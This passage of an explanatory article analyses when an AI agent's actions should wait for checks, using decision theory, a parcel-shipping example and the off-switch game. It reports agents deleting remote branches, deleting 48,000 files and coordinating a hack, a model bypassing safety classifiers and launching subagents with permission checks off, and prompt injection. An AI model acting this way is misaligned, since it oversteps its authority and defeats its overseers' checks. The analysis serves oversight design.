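# When should an AI agent's proposed action wait for verification?

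## What is decided when an agent's action is held for a check?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages, editing records or making purchases. Some of these actions will be wrong, and a wrong action, unlike a wrong sentence in a chat, changes something outside the conversation. Developers therefore make some actions wait until a person or a program has checked them. Waiting prevents some of the harm, but it also stops useful work, takes time and uses the reviewer's attention, so whether an action should wait depends on the action.

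Suppose a shop's agent is about to send a parcel to an address the customer gave sixty days ago. Nothing has contradicted the address since, but the customer may have moved. The parcel may hold printed papers, which the shop could cheaply reprint and post again, or something valuable. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses this pair of shipments to show that doubt about the address does not by itself determine what the agent should do. The address, its age and its source are identical in both cases, so a score that measures only how reliable the remembered address is would be the same for both. Yet the agent should ship the papers without checking, because asking the customer again would cost more than the occasional lost envelope. It should confirm the address before shipping the valuable item, and should not ship it if nobody can confirm the address.

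### Acting, checking and abstaining

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 developers, defines a software agent as software that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. The definition excludes AI that only completes lines of code. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes the language model as only one part of such a system. The model proposes an action, a layer of software called the harness passes the proposal to a tool, and the tool changes an environment such as a code repository or a live shop. The system does all this under authority delegated by a user or institution. Approval gates are part of the harness, so they can hold an action even when the model would have gone ahead with it.

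A check, or verification, is any step that gathers evidence on whether a proposed action is right before the action takes effect. For the parcel, it could be a message to the customer, a lookup in another database or a clerk's glance at the order. Holding an action means keeping it from taking effect until a check has finished. The reviewer is the person, fixed rule or classifier that does the check. A classifier is a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a round of human review in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Review latency is the time from the action's proposal to the reviewer's decision, including any queue. If an address waits forty minutes while a clerk handles other orders and then takes one minute to confirm, the latency is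 forty-one minutes.

An agent can act at once, wait for a check, or abstain, which means dropping the action. Every hold ends in either acting or abstaining. The check provides evidence for that decision, so holding is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision.

Evaluators have tended to treat a pause as a failure. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that the usual benchmarks count completed tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly can get full credit, while one that takes extra steps to check may hit the step limit and get none. They call the resulting incentive to proceed "compliance bias". Their proposed remedy, "informed abstention", blocks the next tool call and then asks the user, runs one limited check or hands the matter to a person. In the vocabulary above, that is a hold rather than an abstention. The stale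 address is an example of what they call a verification gap, where the agent cannot confirm something its next step depends on. Even a true abstention need not end the task, because an agent that abandons the shipment to the old address can still ask for a new address and propose another shipment.

### What each choice costs

The most obvious loss comes from wrong actions. If an action is wrong with probability p, and carrying out a wrong action causes a loss of L, an agent that ships without checking loses p × L per parcel on average. The papers and the valuable item have the same p but different L.

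L can vary enormously within a single product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports a model's grades for the severity of harmful actions, from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible and affects only the user's own workspace, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on, scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. These grades are not sums of money, but they suggest why it means little to ask whether "an agent's actions" in general need approval.

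Estimating p is difficult because models tend to be overconfident. Wang and colleagues therefore combine a model's reported confidence with the age of the stored claim, its source and its consistency with other records. They then correct the estimate using cases where the truth is known.

The harm is weighed against A, the loss from abstaining. When the agent drops a shipment, a customer doesn't get a parcel and the shop may lose a sale. Wang and colleagues count this loss for every abstention, whether or not the address was right. Without such a penalty, a gate that declined every action would look perfect, because it would do no harm and run no checks. Users complain about both too little caution and too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of user-reported failures, has separate categories for agents that take consequential steps without asking and agents that ask when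 they should have gone ahead.

Each minute that a check delays the action costs d, so the clerk's forty-one minutes cost 41d. Treating d as constant is a simplification. If the courier collects at five o'clock, an hour's delay in the morning matters very little, but an hour's delay at half past four means waiting another day. The check's other costs, such as wages or a lookup fee, make up c.

The reviewer's attention also belongs in c, though it fits there badly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical guards, one that sends its human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second guard's reviewer is clicking from habit and lets a malicious action through, even though this guard provides more oversight on paper. Asking about the printed papers thus leaves the reviewer less attentive when the valuable parcel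 comes up an hour later. A formula that treats each check separately will miss this effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

### How much a verdict should change the estimate

Checks are fallible, and r is the probability that a check's verdict is right. The miss rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post of March 2026, calls these the false-negative and false-positive rates and notes that in practice a stricter reviewer misses less but blocks more good work. Wang and colleagues use a single r for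 both kinds of error in their simplest case, which assumes that the miss rate and the false alarm rate both equal 1 − r. The two rates are rarely equal for real reviewers, but the assumption simplifies the arithmetic.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to follow with whole-number counts of cases than with percentages, a finding that *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* traces to experiments by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage. So take 100 parcels, with p = 0.10 and r = 0.9. Ten addresses are out of date and ninety are good. The check refutes nine of the ten bad addresses and confirms the other one by mistake. Among the ninety good addresses it confirms 81 and wrongly refutes nine. Altogether 82 addresses come back confirmed, and one of them is bad. Eighteen come back refuted, and nine of them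 are bad. In symbols:

P(wrong, given a confirmation) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r] = 0.01 / 0.82 ≈ 0.012

P(wrong, given a refutation) = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)] = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.50

If a check is right nine times in ten, a confirmation cuts the risk that the address is bad from one in ten to about one in eighty. A refutation raises that risk only to one in two. Good addresses outnumber bad ones nine to one, so the check wrongly flags about as many good addresses as it correctly flags bad ones.

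As agents improve, a larger share of alarms are false, even if the check stays as good as before. Suppose only one address in a hundred is out of date. Among 1,000 parcels, the check then refutes nine of the ten bad addresses and 99 of the 990 good ones, so only one alarm in twelve is genuine. The miss rate also differs from the share of approved actions that are wrong. In the example with 100 parcels, the check misses one bad address in ten, but only one approved parcel in 82 goes astray, and a developer could truthfully advertise either figure.

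### Where wrong actions come from

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy or, in the shop's case, using the out-of-date address. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows those instead of the user's. For the shop, that might be an email announcing a "new address" for the valuable parcel. Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

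Two incidents from the company's internal log involved no attacker. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent deleted the branches on the remote server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In the other, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

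The two incidents call for different checks. Looking up who owned the job might have exposed a mistake within seconds and with little effort. Only the user could have settled the question about the branches, because the missing fact was what the user had meant. Planted instructions are harder still to check. A reviewer who reads the same forged email may believe it too, so calling the telephone number already on file has a better r than replying to the sender. The value of r therefore depends on both the reviewer and the kind of error.

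A misaligned agent may work against the check. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that they served the user's task and not an independent goal. The company nonetheless raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's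 agents coordinated that summer. For the arithmetic above, the agent's motive matters less than whether its action reaches the reviewer, because the reviewer's accuracy has no effect on actions that bypass the check.

### Before, during and after the action

People also supervise agents when there is no proposed action to hold. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results afterwards. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with robots, likewise distinguishes between approval before execution, the power to interrupt or take over during it, and inspection afterwards.

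These moments differ in how much a reviewer can still change. Before the shop hands over the parcel, a clerk can correct the address and no harm follows. While the parcel is in the van, the shop may be able to recall it if somebody notices the mistake in time. After a stranger has signed for it, the shop can ask for it back and update its records for the next order. Watching an agent at work adds no delay unless the watcher steps in, which makes it attractive for long tasks, but it offers little protection against a delete command that finishes before anyone has read it. Review afterwards doesn't delay the action either, and whether it is enough depends on what the shop can still undo.

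In a chain of actions, a check after one action is also a check before the next. Anthropic's coding agent checks both before and after actions. A classifier judges certain actions before they run, and a separate scan looks for planted instructions in what a tool returns before the agent reads it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also count it as a verification gap when an agent has acted but cannot tell whether the action worked. If the courier's website times out after the agent books a shipment, the agent should find out whether the parcel has already gone before sending another.

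## When is a check worth its cost?

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after the information arrives instead of before. It is zero when every possible answer would lead to the same choice. For example, a shop could phone each customer before posting a parcel, but if the clerk would post it whatever the customer said, the call has no value, even though the shop would know more after it. Ronald Howard worked out this idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a construction company bidding for a contract.

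It is easy to get the calculation wrong by asking how much risk a check removes from the proposed action. Wang and colleagues, who devised the example of the two shipments, prove that a check scored in this way never has a positive value. Suppose, as before, that one address in ten is out of date (p = 0.10) and the check is right nine times in ten (r = 0.9). Let a lost parcel cost 50. Posting the parcel unchecked then has an expected loss of 0.10 × 50 = 5. A confirmation, which comes with probability 0.82, lowers the expected loss of posting to about 0.61. A refutation, which comes with probability 0.18, raises it to 25. The average over the two verdicts is

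0.82 × 0.61 + 0.18 × 25 = 0.5 + 4.5 = 5

which is exactly where it started. The verdicts sort the parcels into a safer and a riskier group, but if the shop posts both groups, just as many go astray. Subtract the price of the check and the score is negative, so an agent that checks only when this score is positive will never check anything.

The saving comes from not posting parcels whose addresses the check refutes. If dropping a shipment costs A = 10, each of these parcels costs 10 instead of an expected 25. The agent's average cost falls from 5 to 0.5 + 0.18 × 10 = 2.3, so the check saves an average of 2.7 before subtracting its own cost.

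### How the stakes change the answer

Let the check cost c = 1, leave delay aside, and let L vary. An agent that checks and then follows the verdict pays for the check, loses L on each bad address that the check misses, and pays A for each address that the check refutes. The expected costs are:

Acting: pL = 0.10L

Checking: c + p(1 − r)L + [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]A = 1 + 0.01L + 1.8 = 2.8 + 0.01L

Abstaining: A = 10

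Checking is better than acting when 0.09L exceeds 2.8, or L is above about 31. It is better than abstaining when 0.01L is below 7.2, or L is below 720. The agent should therefore act when L is below about 31, check when it is between 31 and 720, and abstain when it is above 720.

| Loss if wrong (L) | Act | Check, then choose | Abstain | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 | Act |
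| 50 | 5 | 3.3 | 10 | Check |
| 100 | 10 | 3.8 | 10 | Check |
| 500 | 50 | 7.8 | 10 | Check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 10 | Abstain |

The agent would ignore the verdict in the top and bottom rows. At L = 15, posting to a refuted address has an expected loss of only 7.5, which is less than the cost of dropping the shipment, so the agent would post the parcel anyway. At L = 1,000, the agent would not post the parcel even to a confirmed address. One confirmed parcel in 82 goes astray, so the expected loss is about 12, which is more than the cost of dropping the shipment. The verdict can change the decision only between L = 20 and L = 820, and near either end of that range the check saves less than its cost of 1.

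Wang and colleagues prove that this order of acting, checking and abstaining holds for any p and for any r better than a coin toss, although the middle range disappears if checking costs too much. In the example, it disappears once the check costs 7.2 or more, including any cost of delay, because that is the most a verdict can save. The saving peaks at L = 100, where acting and abstaining are equally good. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025), an economics paper, likewise finds that a check is most valuable near the point where the decision would flip. It also models a reward for being the first to discover something, which can lead people to investigate when the result won't affect their decision. A reviewer paid per fault found would have a similar incentive.

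An agent should stop checking when the stakes are highest because the check makes errors. For every thousand parcels, it lets ten bad ones through, however much each is worth, so when L is high enough, abstaining without a check costs less. A perfect check has no upper limit on L. With r = 1, the agent pays 1 for the check and abstains on the one address in ten that is bad, for an average cost of 2 at any L above 10. Such a check is worth having at arbitrarily high stakes as long as it costs less than (1 − p)A, here 9. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the upper limit from 720 to 7,920, but the lower one only from 31 to 21.

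Using a single r for both misses and false alarms hides a difference that matters when choosing a reviewer. Lowering the miss rate from 10% to 2% while the false alarm rate stays at 10% raises the upper limit from 720 to 3,560. Lowering the false alarm rate to 2% instead raises the upper limit only to 792, but it reduces the lower limit to 23. For valuable parcels, the shop should therefore pay for a check that misses few bad addresses, and for cheap parcels it should look for one that seldom blocks good addresses.

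### Thresholds on probability

The same reasoning applies when the stakes are fixed and the probability varies. Horvitz applied it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

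Start with acting and doing nothing. Let H be the harm of unwanted help compared with doing nothing, and B the benefit of wanted help. The two options are equally good when the probability that the user wants help is

p* = H / (H + B)

If unwanted help does four times as much harm as wanted help does good, the program should act only when the probability that the user wants help is above 80%. Asking usually annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted calendar window would, but it also gives an interested user less than immediate help. The program therefore needs one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting. The threshold for acting rises when a user is deep in other work, because an unwanted window does more harm, and falls when a user is in a hurry, because missing help does more harm. Users could also set the thresholds themselves, without assigning a value to each outcome.

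Horvitz uses the probability that the action is right, whereas p is the probability that it is wrong. For a parcel with L = 100, and with A, r and c as above, the shop's agent should post it when p is below about 2.4%, check when p is between 2.4% and 44%, and abstain above that. For L = 1,000, it should check when p is between 0.2% and 7.4%, so no single confidence cut-off, such as "ask when less than 90% sure", works for both parcels.

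Using a fixed risk threshold to decide when to check an action can fail even when the possible losses are equal. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of methods for estimating when agents will fail, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer should compare the expected result of intervening with that of letting the agent continue. Two tasks may be equally likely to fail, yet a quick question could rescue one while the other has gone too far for any intervention to help. Where the agent should look for an answer also depends on why it is uncertain. Only the user could have settled what "clean up old branches" meant, but a user may not know a technical fact that the records contain, so an agent that asks the user whenever its confidence is low will sometimes ask about things it should look up.

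### Testing the rule in a gate

Wang and colleagues built the calculation into a program called AMV-Guard, which sits between the model that proposes an action and the tool that carries it out. For each action that would change something, a language model and a set of rules identify the remembered facts the action depends on. The program estimates how likely each fact is to be wrong and computes the value of every available check, given the loss the action could cause. It runs the most valuable check, updates the estimates by Bayes' rule and recomputes the values. When no check is worth its cost, it allows the action or abstains. It also refuses any action with more than a 5% probability of serious harm. If a check shows that a necessary fact is wrong, the agent can propose a different action.

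The researchers tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing Wi-Fi settings. After the agent had stored its facts, the researchers changed some of those facts without notifying it. They also made some checks unreliable, contradictory or unavailable. The test had 640 instances, each run with three random seeds. A static policy used the same estimates as AMV-Guard but chose its checks in advance, without adapting to earlier verdicts.

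| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Mean cost of checks | Cases with an allowed action | Harm from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.8% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.976 | 62.7% | 28.0% |
| Static | 0% | 1.843 | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.2% | 7.0% |

Checking everything cost more than AMV-Guard and still let harmful actions through in nearly a quarter of cases. That policy did not weigh the remaining risk against the possible loss before going ahead. Neither AMV-Guard nor the static policy let any harmful actions through, but AMV-Guard cost one-third less because it chose its checks adaptively. The safety came from parts that both policies had: corrected probabilities, a loss for each action and the option of abstaining.

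AMV-Guard allowed an action in only 44% of cases, but two thirds of the original actions were harmful, and it allowed every safe one. The other allowed actions came after the agent had revised its plan. The high share of harmful actions limits how far the result applies, because refusing was usually right in this test, while an agent in ordinary use proposes mostly acceptable actions. The experiment does not measure how much AMV-Guard's false alarms would hinder users in ordinary use.

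The 7% harm rate qualifies the zero more directly. Wang and colleagues calculated the zero without 40 of the 640 instances, in which the agent had chosen the wrong action or misunderstood the user's intention from the start. Checking an address cannot help if the agent is sending the wrong item. The zero therefore covers only harm from outdated facts, which is part of the harm a user bears. Even for outdated facts, it rests on about 400 distinct harmful cases, too few to rule out a miss rate of 0.5%, which would matter if L were very large.

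The researchers also tested a simpler version of the gate on 100 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps. It let through about 16% of the harmful actions, up from zero in the earlier test, and agents completed 28% of tasks with it, against 35.5% with no gate. It cost 21% less than the static policy, although with so few tasks the uncertainty is wide.

A separate experiment supports the central idea more cleanly because it changed only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the stored facts constant, with 500 instances at each level. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. It let no harmful action through at high loss but did so in 64% of cases at medium loss, because the rule accepts errors whose expected cost is below the cost of preventing them. Whether a user would accept these errors depends on whether the loss figures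 were right.

### Checks that pay only in pairs

At L = 1,000, if only one check is available, the agent in the running example should abstain without checking, because no single verdict could make posting the parcel worthwhile. Two checks together can. Suppose the shop can also telephone the customer, again at a cost of 1 and with r = 0.9, and that the call's errors are independent of the database lookup's. The agent calls only if the lookup confirms the address. Among 1,000 parcels, 730 pass both checks, and only one of these has a bad address. The average cost per parcel is 1 for the lookup, 0.82 for the calls, 1 for the bad address that gets through and 2.7 for the parcels not posted. The total is 5.52, compared with 10 for abstaining without checking.

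A program that looks only one check ahead will miss pairs of checks that are worthwhile only together. With AMV-Guard's development settings, one-step planning carried out just 17% of the safe actions. When Wang and colleagues let the program consider pairs of checks whenever no single check seemed worthwhile, it carried out all of them, still without letting a harmful one through. The mean cost of checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21, so one-step planning had kept costs down mainly by abandoning safe actions.

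The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes, and language models may make the same ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict, before work began, whether they would succeed at software tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A developer who multiplies the error rates of several model reviewers, as the parcel example does, may badly overestimate how reliable their agreement is.

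### Letting a person decide

The calculations so far treat a verdict as evidence and leave the choice to the agent, but when a person must approve an action, a refusal is usually final. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent gains by handing over the decision. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human.

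If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting then keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero, so its expected value is never lower than that of acting or switching off. It is strictly higher if the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. This is similar to the result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

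Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant can book an expensive hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6 and then gains 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40.5 for asking and 40 for booking at once. Asking is still better, but only if disturbing Alice takes away less than 0.5, and the theorem that favors asking assumes it takes away nothing.

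It also assumes that Alice makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely approvals follow the action's real value. The subtracted term is the value that would be lost if the overrulings came at random. A confident robot facing an erratic human does better by acting or switching itself off. In the second hotel example, Neth finds that booking without asking becomes the better choice once about 1.2%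 of Alice's answers are wrong.

This is consistent with the value of information, because learning a verdict is different from having to obey it. At L = 15, a free check of the address could not hurt an agent that was allowed to ignore the result. An agent that had to drop every refuted parcel would lose 1.95 on average, compared with 1.5 if it posted them all. A compulsory veto is worth having only if the agent would follow the verdict anyway or its own judgement is suspect.

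That last condition is Neth's main worry. An agent that overrules a person because the person is probably mistaken is relying on its prior estimate of what the person wants, and uncertainty about that was the reason for having an off switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when an AI system has information the human lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes has it avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. These results concern agents that choose whether to defer. A gate outside the model can enforce the hold whatever the agent's estimates are, but it will also cause some needless refusals. How many depends on the accuracy of human reviewers, which the theory leaves open.

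### When the inputs are wrong

The thresholds are only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate them, and p is the least certain of these. If the true p is 0.10 but the agent estimates it at 0.01, the agent will start checking at L = 231 instead of 31. It will post a parcel with L = 200 without checking, at a true expected cost of 20, when a check would have reduced that to 4.8. At L = 1,000, it will check the address and trust the confirmation when it should have abstained.

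When Wang and colleagues fed AMV-Guard the agent's raw confidence, it ran no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.8% of cases, almost as many as with no gate. After they corrected the confidence values against known outcomes, the same decision rule let none through. With only a tenth of the correction data, it let harmful actions through in 3.4% of cases and also stopped 14% of the safe actions. A developer without a record of past errors therefore can't expect to match the published result.

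Other measurements suggest that overconfidence is common. Kaddour and colleagues had agents review finished work on 100 difficult coding tasks. Agents built on Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but 22% of the attempts had succeeded. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the gap may have changed. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents using GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with an average gap between stated confidence and actual success of 0.24 to 0.66. Average task success across five models also fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the researchers asked for more elaborate reports of uncertainty.

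A developer can correct an agent's average overconfidence by rescaling its confidence scores. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling can't help an agent distinguish its successes from its failures. Agents reviewing finished work rated a success higher than a failure only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agents' confidence often fell during a task, but by similar amounts whether they went on to succeed or fail. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped two of the three models somewhat, at about twice the cost, but with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

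The method is still useful when estimates of which actions are wrong are poor, because the shop can still tell the papers from the valuable parcel. It just can't tell which parcels of equal value are going to risky addresses.

Agents can perhaps learn to judge their chances of success better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the outcomes of past attempts turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of whether it would finish its task. That signal differs from p, because an agent may be likely to fail at a task although its next action is harmless, or likely to succeed through an action that nobody would have approved. A developer also cannot convert one into the other by multiplying probabilities across steps. Lin and colleagues show that if two steps each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed can be anywhere from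 zero to one half, depending on how their errors are related. In their experiments, on runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

Estimates of L can be rougher. An agent that puts L at 150 will choose to check, and that remains the right choice even if the true figure is almost five times higher or lower. The greater danger is underestimating a very large L. If L is really 10,000, checking and trusting the verdict leads to an average loss of 102.8, against 10 for abstaining, whereas abstaining too readily never loses more than 10. The estimate should also include rare disasters. If the loss from a mistake is usually 50 but is 50,000 one time in a hundred, the average is about 550, and an action that looked barely worth checking is close to the point where the agent should drop it. Wang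 and colleagues took their losses from a simulator. Without one, somebody has to specify the losses, and as they point out, a mistake there shifts the threshold between acting and declining without anyone noticing.

Even c may depend on things the agent can't see. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, each of which can search for a missing fact, ask, or get on with other work. They prove that no rule that treats each agent separately is always optimal, because one agent's question delays the answers to the others. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. For the shop, c is higher for a call about the valuable parcel when another agent is already waiting for the same clerk.

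## How does being able to undo an action change the answer?

The thresholds in the parcel example treat every wrongly addressed parcel as lost, but the shop can sometimes get one back. If somebody notices the mistake while the parcel is still in the van, the courier returns it for a fee. Let u be the probability that somebody notices a wrong action in time and undoes it. Let U, which stood for the human's valuation in the off-switch game, now stand for the cost of undoing. An average over the two outcomes then replaces L in the earlier formulas:

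effective loss = uU + (1 − u)L

Suppose the parcel is worth 500 and a recall costs 10. With the other numbers as before, checking is worthwhile when the loss is between about 31 and 720. If the shop catches 95% of its wrong shipments in time, the effective loss is 9.5 + 25 = 34.5, so checking is slightly cheaper, at an average of 3.15 compared with 3.45 for acting at once. If the shop catches 97%, with everything else unchanged, the effective loss is 24.7 and acting at once is cheaper.

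The agent should skip the check only when u is above 95.7%. That threshold rises to 97.9% for a parcel worth 1,000 and 99.8% for one worth 10,000, because the shop must be more certain of noticing a mistake when there is more to lose. If a recall costs more than 31, the agent should not skip the check, however certain the shop is of noticing. Even a modest chance of recall can justify an action that the agent would otherwise drop. Without that chance, the parcel worth 1,000 was too risky to post even after a confirmation, but once u passes 28% the agent should check the address and post the parcel if the check confirms it.

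Whether an action is reversible depends on how soon somebody notices that it was wrong. Suppose a deleted database can be recovered for 48 hours and people notice mistakes at a steady rate. If they take 16 hours on average, they catch 95% of mistakes within the window, and if they take 12 hours, they catch 98%. A window that opens on a Friday evening may close before anyone is back at work. People must react much faster to stop an action partway through. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

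The formula also assumes that errors the check misses are as easy to notice later as any others. Suppose u is still 95%, but only half of the errors the check misses come to light in time, while all the errors it would catch do. Checking then costs 5.35 on average, against 3.45 for acting at once, because the check mostly catches mistakes that the shop would have put right anyway. If instead every error the check misses comes to light, checking costs only 2.9, because a check is worth most when it catches mistakes that nobody would notice afterwards.

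### Keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered whether to develop a natural area when its value might become clearer later. They found that an irreversible choice has a hidden disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to use what people learn afterwards. This holds even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year.

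Suppose the shop's agent finds old sales records that cost 5 a month to store. There is a 20% chance that the tax office will ask for them next month, and not having them would then cost 40. Deleting them today saves 10 over two months but has an expected loss of 8, so the net gain is 2. Keeping them for both months gains nothing. Keeping them for one month and then deleting them only if the tax office hasn't asked is the best option, with an expected gain of 4, because it saves 5 with probability 0.8.

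The option value is how much the chance to decide later adds to the value of keeping the records. Here it is 4, which outweighs the gain of 2 from deleting them today. Nobody has to pay for a check because the information arrives by itself, but it is useful only if the records still exist by then. A soft delete, which hides data at once and erases it after a delay, preserves this option. But if storage cost more than about 6.7 a month, the agent should delete the records today.

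The prospect of learning more can also favour the more committing choice, as Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Suppose a courier offers the shop, today only, a non-refundable delivery slot next month for 6. The shop can fill it with either of two products. One will earn 10 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. If the shop has to choose without knowing which product will sell, the slot is worth 5 on average, so it should decline. If it will find out before filling the slot, the slot is worth 10, so it should buy.

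Epstein's condition concerns how much a larger commitment now adds to the best payoff available later, as a function of what the decision-maker will then believe. Better information favours committing if that function is convex and holding back if it is concave. It is convex for the delivery slot, which lets the shop act on good news, and concave for the deletion, which stops the shop from acting on bad news. An agent that always took the more reversible path when it expected to learn more would therefore make the wrong choice about the delivery slot.

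### Which actions can be undone?

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides agents' actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside the agent. The table uses these classes, with some added examples.

| Class | Files and databases | Email | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read a file | Search the inbox | Look up a balance |
| Exactly undoable | Create a file, then delete it | Save a draft, then discard it | Prepare a transfer, then cancel it before submission |
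| Compensable | Publish a wrong price, then correct it and refund buyers | Send a wrong date, then a correction | Book a ticket, then cancel it for a fee |
| Irreversible | Delete the only copy of some data | Send a medical record to a stranger | Make a transfer that has settled |

In the formula, actions that can be undone exactly have a U close to zero, those that can only be compensated for have a U that includes the fee or the apology, and irreversible ones have a u of zero. Zhai and colleagues argue that these costs depend on the action, not the agent, since a better planner cannot unsend an email. This is true after the email is sent, but before then a better agent can still lower p or leave the irreversible step until the end, when it knows more.

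How a sent email is classified depends heavily on what people will accept as a remedy. A correction is good enough for a wrong meeting time but does little for a leaked medical record. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, while Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, calls it irreversible because he counts an effect as reversible only if the software running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot.

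An owner can completely undo a deletion if another copy of the data survives somewhere, but no backup can undo a disclosure, because someone else now has a copy. The owner can sometimes make the disclosed information useless, for instance by changing a leaked password, but a patient cannot change a medical history. Taking snapshots of an agent's work therefore protects against deletions but hardly at all against leaks.

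Whether an action can be undone can depend on how it is carried out, even for the same kind of action on the same kind of object. Metere's design treats a file write as reversible if it passes through a buffer that can discard it, and as irreversible if it bypasses the buffer. One company encountered this difference with its own database in April 2026.

### What happened when agents deleted live data

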